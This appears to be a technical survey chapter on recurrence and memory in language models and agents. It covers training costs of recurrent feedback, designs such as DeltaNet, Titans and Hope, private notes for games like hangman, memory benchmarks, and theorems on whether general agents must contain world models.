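A model can carry a state through a text by feeding a deep layer's result into a shallow layer at the next token. This barely slows text generation, since the model produces tokens one at a time anyway. But it slows training, because each token has to wait for the one before it, while an ordinary transformer can process all 4,000 tokens of a passage at once. This is probably the main reason why large language models don't work this way.

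Several recent designs approximate the feedback during training by making repeated passes over the passage, each of which processes all tokens in parallel. The first pass uses no feedback. In each later pass, every token receives the deep state that the previous token had in the pass before. After k passes, a chain of feedback can be at most k−1 tokens long. Such a model can carry a state indefinitely when generating text, but it trains only on short chains, so it may not learn to keep a state accurate for long.

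T2MLR (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, *T^2MLR*, 2026) is a design of this kind. It sends the feedback from a later middle layer to an earlier one, on the theory that the middle of a transformer does most of the abstract reasoning. It normally refines the feedback 16 times in training. In one test, a small model had to track shuffles of five objects and, after each shuffle, look up a random code for the current arrangement in a list at the start of the input. T2MLR was almost perfect on sequences of up to 32 shuffles, the longest it had trained on. A transformer and an LSTM of the same size failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps. The transformer lacked the depth to track the shuffles, and the LSTM had to fit the whole list into a fixed-size state.

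The gains on ordinary language were smaller. Cai and colleagues trained models of about 136 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and tested them on seven benchmarks. The transformer averaged 42.8%, and the best T2MLR, with feedback across only six of its 30 layers, averaged 44.1%. Feedback across all 30 layers gave 43.4%. Cai and colleagues didn't estimate how much these scores vary between training runs, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain. T2MLR also took two to four times as long to train, and a transformer given the same training time could beat it.

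Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, reduced the training cost to about 1.2 times that of a transformer by using at most two passes. They asked what a developer should do with spare compute when good text is scarce: repeat the text, or add feedback? Their models had 60 to 778 million parameters. When the budget allowed the transformer two passes through the data, the answer depended on the amount of distinct text:

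- With 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter, feedback needed 8% more compute to reach the same loss.
- With 100, it saved 15 to 18%.
- With 400, it saved 44 to 48%.

These savings assume a fixed model size. According to Huang and colleagues' fitted formula, feedback improves a model as much as adding 10 to 19% more parameters, but uses 20 to 27% more compute. Spending that compute on a larger transformer gave a slightly lower loss in every case the formula covered. But the larger model is more expensive to run, so feedback makes sense for a developer who has to keep the model small. Xiong and colleagues found much the same for looping.

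Recurrence over time can also replace some layers. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared models with about the same compute per step on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, and on predicting web text. Recurrent models did best with two to four layers, while models without recurrence kept improving with more. In Sokoban, at the smallest budget, a four-layer recurrent agent beat the best non-recurrent one, which had eight layers. Anokhin and colleagues also looked inside their recurrent agents and found that a two-layer agent had less complete plans at first than a four-layer one, but caught up within a few moves because it continued planning from one move to the next. Using fewer layers also shortens the wait at each token, which should make sequential training faster.

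Keiblinger accepts sequential training in full. In the recurrence-complete action model, a transformer reads each frame of a terminal screen, and a stack of LSTM layers combines the frames over time and predicts the next keystroke. The training data are editing sessions reconstructed from the histories of GitHub projects. With the number of parameters fixed, the loss fell as a power law in the length L of the training sequences,

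loss ≈ A · L^(−α)

where A and α depend on how long training has run. Longer sequences took proportionally more time per step, yet those runs eventually overtook the shorter ones even when measured by elapsed time. Predictions improved early in the sequences as well as late, so the model wasn't just benefiting from having more context to look back on. This is good evidence that sequential training can repay its cost in this design, but the power law by itself doesn't show that a transformer would do worse.

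### Making recurrence cheaper to train

Mozer and colleagues suggest adding recurrence only after ordinary pretraining, and this seems to work at small scale. Cai and colleagues added T2MLR's feedback to a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 18.0% on MATH500, a harder set. The same model with the same extra training but no feedback scored 35.8% and 12.8%. Looping can also be added after pretraining, as *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes for a 1-billion-parameter model.

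*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) starts the conversion with all the new feedback weights at zero, so the converted model initially makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Training then increases the feedback only where it helps. The recurrent version took about 4.7 hours per pass through the training data, against 2.0 hours for the fastest version tested. At generation time it needs one pass per token, while a model with three loops needs three. Recirculation, a method that needs even less compute, mixes a deep layer's state into a shallower layer of a frozen model. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) questions whether the full deep state should be sent back, since much of it was already present in lower layers.

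Coarse recurrence reduces the number of sequential steps. If a model updates its state once per sentence, and sentences average 20 tokens, a 4,000-token passage needs 200 sequential updates instead of 4,000. Mozer and colleagues cite a model by Borazjanizadeh and McClelland that does this, treating each sentence as one "thought". The model must still use ordinary depth to handle changes within a sentence. That may be enough for a novel, but it may not be for a computer program, where one line can change several variables.

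DeltaNet keeps training fully parallel and changes the update rule instead. Like other linear models, it carries a matrix of stored associations from token to token. Before it writes a new value under some key, it first removes part of whatever was stored there. In mathematical terms, it multiplies the old state by

I − β k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is the key (a vector of length 1) and β sets how much to remove. Along the direction of k, this multiplies the state by 1 − β. In the original version β lies between 0 and 1, so the model can only shrink what it has stored.

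If β can go up to 2, the multiplier can reach −1. The model can then compute parity by flipping a sign each time a 1 arrives. It can also swap two objects. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the formula gives a matrix that exchanges the first and second entries of the state. A series of swaps can produce any rearrangement, so the larger range of β lets the model track shuffled objects. Mamba and ordinary transformers are believed to be unable to do this for sequences of arbitrary length. DeltaProduct, a later variant, applies several such updates per token. Mozer and colleagues report that gated versions of DeltaNet combined with ordinary attention layers do better than either component alone.

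DeltaNet can train in parallel only because its updates are linear, so it can't follow every update rule. A designer who expects a system to follow long programs with many conditional jumps inside the network still has to train it sequentially. Alternatively, the system can write down its progress, which keeps the state outside the network.

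## Deciding what must be remembered, and where

A system that keeps its state outside the network must decide what to store and where. Soar and ACT-R have separate working memory for the current task, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory. Psychologists usually divide declarative memory into episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of facts. In the example of the bankrupt supplier, the memory of the conversation is episodic and the knowledge of the bankruptcy is semantic. Knowing how to find a good replacement is largely procedural.

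These categories describe what a memory contains, and leave open where a machine should keep it. There are roughly five places:

| Place | How long the contents last | Natural use |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One pass, or as long as a recurrent network carries them forward | Working memory |
| Context window (the text a model can attend to at once) | Until the session ends or the window fills up | Working memory and recent events |
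| External store, such as files or a database | Until something deletes them | Events, facts, written instructions |
| Fast weights, which change during use | Until a reset, or until later input overwrites them | A compressed record of what the model has read |
| Slow weights, which change only in training | Until further training | General knowledge and skills |

The last column is only a rough guide. A file can store a skill as a program, and a very long context window can hold months of events.

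### A proof that some memory is necessary

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must pursue several goals in several environments without being told which environment it is in. The test case is a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent knows whether its target is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In the normal version, the "up" action moves the agent up, and in the swapped version it moves the agent down. The fork looks the same in both versions, but the correct action for a given target differs, so the agent has to rely on what happened when it tried those actions earlier.

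The theorem generalises this. The agent turns its history into a memory state by some rule, then chooses an action using only that memory state and its goal. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment stays fixed during an episode, and its identity is the only thing the agent can't observe.
- For some goal, there is a state (the bottleneck) that every sufficiently good policy reaches in both environments, at a set time no later than step T, with probability at least ρ.
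- At the bottleneck, no action is good in both environments, and every good action is worth at least ε_gap more than any other.

Let ε_opt be the largest amount by which the agent falls short of the best achievable reward, over all goals and environments. Let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem says that if

ε_opt < ½ · ρ · γ^T · ε_gap

then the agent's memory at the bottleneck must have a different distribution in the two environments. The proof is short. Equal memory states produce equal choices, and an agent can't usually pick from one set of actions and also usually pick from another that has no member in common with it.

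The distance between the two distributions, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, is at least 1 − 2ε_opt/(ρ γ^T ε_gap). Suppose the agent always reaches the bottleneck within 10 steps (ρ = 1, T = 10), γ is 0.99 and a wrong action reduces the reward by 0.5 (ε_gap). If the agent loses no more than 0.05 of the achievable reward (ε_opt), its two memory distributions must be at least 0.78 apart.

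This is a functional requirement of the purest kind. The rule that turns history into memory can be anything, including one that keeps the whole history, so a transformer with the episode in its context window satisfies the theorem as well as a recurrent network does. Nothing in the theorem calls for memory that outlasts the episode. It doesn't require the agent to remember every difference between environments either. If one action works well in both, the agent can ignore the difference. (A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which such a memory also contains a model of the environment.)

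Another limitation is that the theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which can act as if it knew the environment from the start. The premise can therefore hold only if the clues arrive before the decision. In the grid they don't, because nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in. Any agent has to guess on first reaching the fork, and in at least one version the expected loss from guessing is already too large for the premise to hold. The experiment therefore illustrates the reasoning but isn't strictly a test of the theorem.

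It works well as an illustration. The agent without memory reached its target in only 19% of trials, compared with 50% for picking an arm at random, because contradictory training signals left it unable to settle on an arm at the fork. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded in 88% of trials, and two recurrent agents in 75% and 78%. With eight training runs each, the differences among these three agents are within the noise. A recurrent agent that was told which environment it was in also succeeded in only 78% of trials, so the other recurrent agents' failures probably came from training difficulties rather than a lack of information.

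Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the environment from the agents' internal states. On the first visit to the fork, it did no better than chance. Once an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97 to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without memory.

### The cost of keeping everything

The simplest way to satisfy the theorem is to keep the whole history in the context window and let attention find what matters. While it generates text, a transformer stores two vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Take a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes up

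2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 330 GB, for a single conversation. The model also compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the length. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of memory for agents that use the web, includes histories of over 100 million tokens, which would need about 33 TB.

A million tokens of English text takes up only around 4 MB, so nearly all the memory goes to keeping the text in a form that attention can use immediately. This is the main argument for an external store, from which the system loads only the passages it needs.

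A recurrent model avoids the growth by using a state of fixed size. If each of the same 640 heads carries one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, as in DeltaNet, the state takes up 21 MB however long the text is, as much as the transformer needs for 64 tokens. The saving is possible only because the model discards most of what it reads. A better design has to choose what to keep, unlike simple linear models, which *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) criticizes for just adding each new association to the matrix until it overflows.

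### Titans: keeping what is surprising

Titans contains a small neural network, M, that acts as a memory and whose weights change as the model reads. The model computes a key k_t and a value v_t from each token x_t, and M should learn to return the value when it receives the key. Its error is

ℓ(M; x_t) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

and the update is

S_t = η_t · S_(t−1) − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_(t−1) + S_t

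The gradient ∇ℓ shows how to change M's weights to reduce the error. It is large when the memory predicted badly, and Behrouz and colleagues use it to measure surprise. The number θ_t sets how strongly the model writes the new surprise, η_t how much of the previous update carries over (the momentum), and α_t how much of the old memory fades. All three depend on the current token. The model learns how to set them during ordinary training, and only M changes during use.

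In a toy case, M is a single number that starts at 0, every key is 1, and the value is 10, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and no forgetting. The first token has a gradient of −20, so M moves to 2. When the same token appears again, the gradient is −16, and M moves by 1.6 plus half the previous step, to 4.6. A token that M already predicted correctly would add no new surprise.

Behrouz and colleagues included momentum because people often remember what follows a surprising event, even if it isn't surprising itself. The equation carries the earlier gradient forward, which strengthens the memory of the surprising token, but it is less clear that this stores the unsurprising tokens that follow. Momentum does help in practice. Without it, accuracy on a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing forgetting instead lowered accuracy to 85.6%, and replacing M with a single matrix lowered it to 85.3%.

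To read from the memory, the model passes a query through M without updating M's weights. The version that did best on long texts splits the input into segments. Before processing each segment, it retrieves related material from M and places that material in front of the segment. It then applies attention to both and writes the result back into M. To keep training parallel, the model computes the gradients for all the tokens in a chunk from the weights M had at the start of the chunk.

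With 760 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, the best Titans models averaged 52.5% on eight language and common-sense benchmarks, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for Gated DeltaNet combined with attention. The difference was much larger when a model had to find one item in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. On the hardest version, Titans scored 95.2%, while DeltaNet, Mamba2 and an earlier model with a gradient-trained memory scored zero. A small Titans model also beat GPT-4 at reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents, but only the Titans model had been trained on that task.

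*Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplemented the model and confirmed that the memory makes up for information lost when the input is split into chunks. But when the rest of the network stayed frozen, updating the memory alone wasn't enough for useful learning while the model was running. The parts that read from the memory apparently need to adapt to it as well, which makes it harder to add such a memory to a finished model.

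### Why writing to weights is harder than writing to a file

Titans keeps its memory in fast weights, and what it learns there normally disappears with the context. Storing it in slow weights would make it last, but changing those weights risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as learning new tasks at the expense of old ones.

Correcting one fact in a model can damage another because many memories share the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, w = (1, 0), and its output is the sum of each weight times the matching input. For fact A, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1, which is correct. For fact B, the input is (0.8, 0.6) and the output should be 0 but is 0.8. The smallest change that corrects B gives w = (0.36, −0.48), which lowers the output for A to 0.36 because the two inputs overlap. A real network has billions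 of weights, stores far more facts than this example, and has no index of which weights hold which facts.

Adding a line to a file leaves the other lines unchanged, and a developer can read the line, correct it, delete it or restrict it to certain users. Changing the weights can damage old abilities, so the developer has to test whether they survived and usually has to mix old training data with the new to protect them. Long training on changing data can also leave a network less able to learn new things, a separate problem called loss of plasticity. But knowledge in the weights takes up no space in the context window, and the model can use it without first triggering a lookup.

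*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new lasting memories. In the paper's terms, a transformer has parts that update at only two rates. Attention takes in every token immediately, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change during use.

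Their remedy is to add rates in between. A chain of feedforward blocks replaces the single one, and each block has its own chunk size C. If θ stands for a block's weights and g_t for the error gradient at token t, then at every C-th token

θ_new = θ_old − Σ η_t · g_t

where the sum runs over the latest chunk and η_t is the learning rate. Between those points the block stays as it is. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 8,000. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and training can pass it back to the fast one. The full design, Hope, puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. The modified memory also generates its own training targets and learning rates as it reads.

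In the most relevant experiment, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. With only one language to learn, an ordinary language model did fairly well, and Hope did as well or better. When the models had to learn one language after the other, the ordinary model lost most of what it had learned from the material. A version of Hope with three additional levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had with a single language. In another test, models based on Llama 3 had to learn new categories of text in stages. Hope outperformed both in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation, an older method of protecting important weights, on all three datasets.

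Hope, trained from scratch with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 58.0% on a set of language benchmarks, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. But it was much worse than the transformer at exact recall. When a 16,000-token text contained many similar items and the model had to return the right one, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A hybrid that kept full attention and added the chain of blocks scored 60.8%. Changing weights can therefore supplement attention, but in these models it was a poor replacement when the exact words mattered.

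So far the evidence supports only the claim that the approach mitigates catastrophic forgetting, although Google suggested in its announcement that it could "mitigate or even completely avoid" the problem. Learning two languages in sequence is a short test for a system that might have to learn for years, and even a slow block will eventually overwrite earlier learning if it keeps changing.

### Hangman and private notes

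Some information never appears in the conversation, so even a complete transcript doesn't contain it. Examples are the secret number in the guessing game that Gemini 3 failed and the secret word in hangman. The hangman host has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer every guess consistently. Many chat systems discard a model's private reasoning after each reply, so a word chosen there is lost by the next turn.

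Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a system that sees only the public conversation can't host the game properly. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", and the player guesses "j". If the word is "jazz", the host must say yes, and if it is "fuzz", the host must say no. Such a host has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, and can't be right in both.

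The proof that private memory is necessary holds only if the host must be able to pick any word afresh each game. A model that always derived the same word from the player's opening message could derive it again on every turn. It would stay consistent without private memory, and the player still couldn't work out the word from the board.

Baldelli and colleagues let a program play four turns against the model, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others it asked whether the secret was one of five words that all fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed and hadn't leaked it earlier. They ran a second game the same way, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asked questions. Each setting had 50 games. The table gives the range across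 four open models.

| What the model could see | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Public conversation plus one of four memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The four memory systems, which include the widely used Mem0, save and retrieve facts from the conversation. They failed because the secret never appeared there. External storage can still work, since the successful private note was also text that the scaffold kept and put back into the prompt. The note usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed.

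The scaffold also had to make the model update the note. When the models could choose whether to rewrite it, their hangman scores ranged from 12 to 78%. Qwen3 32B never scored above 20% in the illness game with any kind of memory, so a place to write was not always enough. The results of Baldelli and colleagues support the view that an agent needs somewhere private to write, which a file can provide, and the habit of using it. This is weaker than their claim that private working memory is a necessary architectural component.

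### Whether long inputs and notes are enough

If a text file can hold a secret, ordinary software may be able to supply all the memory a general agent needs. The agent would keep recent material in a long context window, retrieve older material from a store and write notes for everything else, while its weights stay fixed.

This already works fairly well for recalling facts. The questions in LongMemEval cover conversations of more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Beyond the Context Window* (2026). In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 67% of these questions correctly with the full history in its context. Existing memory systems did somewhat worse.

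They then built a harder test, StateMemBench, in which facts change. Suppose a research team decides how many outside annotators to hire from the number of items it has to label, and several sessions later cuts the number of items. An assistant that remembers both statements can still give the old hiring figure, because nobody stated the new one. Other questions involve a temporary exception that has expired, or a value that people mention often but that doesn't apply. The shorter conversations have about 3,000 tokens and the longer ones 7,000 to 15,000, so all of them fit easily in the context window.

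| Memory used with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongMemEval | StateMemBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| Mem0 | 59.4% | 17.7% |
| A-Mem | 51.0% | 19.9% |
| StateMem | 65.6% | 36.3% |

In StateMem, Fan and colleagues' own method, a language model extracts facts and decisions after each turn, records which depend on which, and marks those that newer ones replace. When a fact changes, ordinary code flags everything that depended on it for checking. Marking replaced facts made the largest difference, raising the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. With this model, the overall score was slightly higher without the flags for dependent facts.

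These scores probably make present systems look worse than they are. Fan and colleagues chose scenarios in which simple shortcuts, such as trusting the latest or the most frequent mention, give the wrong answer. They also designed StateMem with the same kinds of error in mind, and they say its lead is an upper bound. All the models were inexpensive and answered without reasoning first. With the full history, the best of them, GPT-5.4-Nano, scored 27.7%. A check on LongMemEval found no benefit from turning reasoning on, but it used only 50 questions, and none came from the scenarios chosen to defeat shortcuts.

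Still, neither a longer context window nor better retrieval can fix an error that occurs at 3,000 tokens. In one part of LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong even though the prompt contained all the evidence it needed. Automated judges attributed 16 of those errors to using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human reviewers gave that explanation less often, so the true number may be lower.

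Changing only the final prompt produced the most informative result. The new prompt instructed the model to list each relevant value with all its revisions in order, recalculate anything that depended on them, and only then answer. On a sample of 60 questions, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model and the memory system. A control prompt gave the model the same material and the same space for notes, but no instructions about revisions. Compared with this control, the instructions accounted for 15 to 32 points of the gain. The models could already work out the current state, and a few sentences of text were enough to bring out much of that ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lack a necessary component.

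The case for notes is therefore good where the memory is a fact, a decision or a plan. Someone has to design the bookkeeping, but the scaffold can handle it. Accuracy on questions alone won't show whether a particular design is sound. *MemTrace* (2026) points out that final answers can't properly compare systems that write, update and retrieve memories in very different ways.

Skills are a harder case, because practice may teach things that notes can't capture. The two-language experiment is some evidence that changing weights helps with this kind of learning, though it involved at most hours of reading rather than a year of practice. A convincing test would give two agents the same job for months, let both keep notes, and let only one also train on its experience. StateMemBench and LongMemEval don't test this, because their questions have short factual answers that fit in a note.

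## Deciding whether a world model is necessary

A world model predicts how an environment will change. Given the current state and an action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. A planner can use it to compare actions before taking any of them, but researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an intelligent agent needs one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment doesn't have to store a description of its surroundings. He expected intelligent behaviour to emerge from a loop of sensing and acting. Conant and Ashby had taken the opposite view in 1970 with their good-regulator theorem, usually summarised as "every good controller of a system must be a model of that system".

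The proof supports a much weaker claim than the summary. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, the proof shows that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed mapping from states to actions as a model. But the mapping may assign the same action to every state, in which case the controller may contain no information about its environment.

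Richens and colleagues prove a stronger claim, that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people use "world model" for anything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues define it as any set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities with a bounded error. Such a model may be an explicit, separate component that the system can run to make predictions, or it may be implicit information about the environment that shows only in how the system acts.

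### The agent and its goals

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the exact state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals combine simple ones, in a fixed order or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

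The agent takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot stands at a sticking door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push, and the robot can always close it and try again. To meet its goal, the robot must either press a red button and then open the door *at most* k times in 10 pushes, or press a blue button and then open it *more than* k times. Its first button press commits it to one of these alternatives, and it can't influence the count after that.

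| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k openings (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best choice changes from blue to red at k = 3. An observer who knows nothing about the door can give the robot the goal for each k, see where its choice changes, and infer that a push works about 3 times in 10. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole environment. The observer only needs to know how the robot would act.

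A less competent robot can choose the worse button only when that button's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.5, it could make a mistake at k = 2 or k = 3, but not at k = 1 or k = 4. Its choice then changes somewhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Brooks's robot can't rely on sensing the world here because it has to commit before the first push. If it could try the door a few times first, it could start out knowing nothing. The proof therefore concerns what an agent must know when it commits, even if the agent learned it only a minute earlier.

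### How accurate the model has to be

Each push uses up two sub-goals and the button uses one, so a goal of depth n allows (n − 1)/2 pushes. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 0.07 |
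| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 101 | 0.014 |

An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 has the same error bound as a perfect agent on goals of depth 11. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need an accurate model for long tasks even if they often fail. The conclusion holds only if the agent reaches that fraction on *every* goal the proof uses, including those where one alternative is almost hopeless.

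In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability. An agent that treats the event as impossible is off by only 0.01, which is within the bound, so agents need not know about rare events. For this event, the bound falls below the probability only at depths above 199, or about 100 attempts. All these figures are limits on what an observer can infer from behaviour, and the agent may know more.

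### Agents that need less

A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy doesn't narrow the range of values that any single transition probability could have. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target at the next step. For example, it may know that the left road is clear more often than the right one without knowing whether the figures are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

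An agent with a single long-term purpose also needs very little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and learns which policy is optimal for one particular reward. The observer gains exactly

(number of states) × log2(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. It is therefore the variety of goals that forces an agent to have a detailed model. A chess program can be superb and carry almost no information about anything else.

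### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and recovered a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 halved the error, but increasing it to 600 hardly reduced it further.

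The method worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. However, the agents were model-based and learned explicit transition probabilities, which they used to plan. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 would typically be off by about 0.03. This probably explains why the error stopped falling. The experiment shows that an observer can read out a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

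### Relaxing the assumptions

The original theorem applies only to agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to random policies, provided δ is below one half. Above that, the agent could choose the button by tossing a coin and succeed at least half as often as the best policy while knowing nothing about the door. The extension's bound is also looser, at 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 101.

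Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the original proof unnatural. "Open the door exactly 25 times in 50 pushes" is a single goal to a person, but in the formal language it is a list of more than 100 trillion alternative sequences. Cifuentes shows that two sequences are enough. Suppose a perfect agent would rather aim for three failed pushes in a row than one successful push, but prefers aiming for one success to aiming for four failures in a row. These two choices show that the probability of a push opening the door is between 0.28 and 0.32. This answers part of the objection, though people rarely set goals of this kind either.

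Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds in the harder case where the agent can't see the exact state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after the first choice the agent can wander at random until it succeeds, and it may never know that it has. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent is penalized for being slow.

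Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes the more natural approach of having the agent bet on its own future observations. Different hidden environments can produce identical observations, so an observer can't always recover the hidden transition probabilities. But to bet well, an agent must distinguish in memory any histories that require clearly different predictions. This result agrees with Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory.

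Nayebi also replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, an agent that loses 5% of its achievable success can choose the worse side at most 9% of the time. An average is a much more realistic measure of competence, but it weakens the conclusion. Part of the error bound is at least as large as the average loss and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. An agent can do well on average and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

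Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, treat this unevenness as the normal case. They prove that if an agent isn't optimal and decides from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1, it will exceed that failure rate at some depth. This happens because small disadvantages multiply. For example, an agent that is 95% as good as the best policy at one step, and has to repeat that step 100 times, ends up with 0.6% of the best success rate. Richens and colleagues' observation that the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows doesn't apply to such agents, because δ can't stay fixed. Their theorem still applies at any depth where the agent stays within some δ.

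Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent rarely fails at goals that isolate a transition, its implied estimate of that transition's probability must be accurate. At n = 100, they calculate a maximum error of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. However, to certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method only audits known environments. It supports no conclusion about transitions on which the agent performs poorly, since the cause could be bad planning or a bad model.

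In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, it planned with an explicit learned model.

All of these extensions still assume that the agent can always return and try again. A robot that breaks a vase by dropping it can't drop it again, so nobody could test its knowledge of vases with goals that require 50 attempts. Richens and colleagues reply that their assumptions are standard and describe the simplest interesting environments. They add that realistic environments would probably demand more of an agent, which is plausible, though they don't prove it.

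### When the environment itself changes

An agent that can achieve many goals in one environment may still fail when the environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which keeps its losses small across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and that this model approaches the true one as the agent approaches optimality. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition. To control an outcome however the rest of the environment is disturbed, an agent has to know what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

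This is a stronger requirement than the one for new goals. Suppose each state records whether there is smoke and whether the alarm is ringing. Transition probabilities show how often the two occur together after each action, and an agent can plan perfectly with them as long as the environment stays the same. But they don't show whether smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm produces smoke, which the agent needs to know once somebody disconnects the alarm.

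Nayebi shows that even an exact transition model is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. For example, if half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering.

How much an agent must know therefore depends on the kind of generality it has. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent must succeed in a wide range of environments, so the causal theorem applies if the agent has to cope with changes it hasn't had time to explore.

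### From the theorem to an architecture

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines the model, so anyone who knows how the agent would act on each goal can calculate the transition probabilities. The proof doesn't show that the agent stores those probabilities in a separate module or plans with them. They acknowledge that they prove the existence of a model, not its use. The paper has appeared as both *General agents contain world models* and *General agents need world models*, and "contain" describes the result better.

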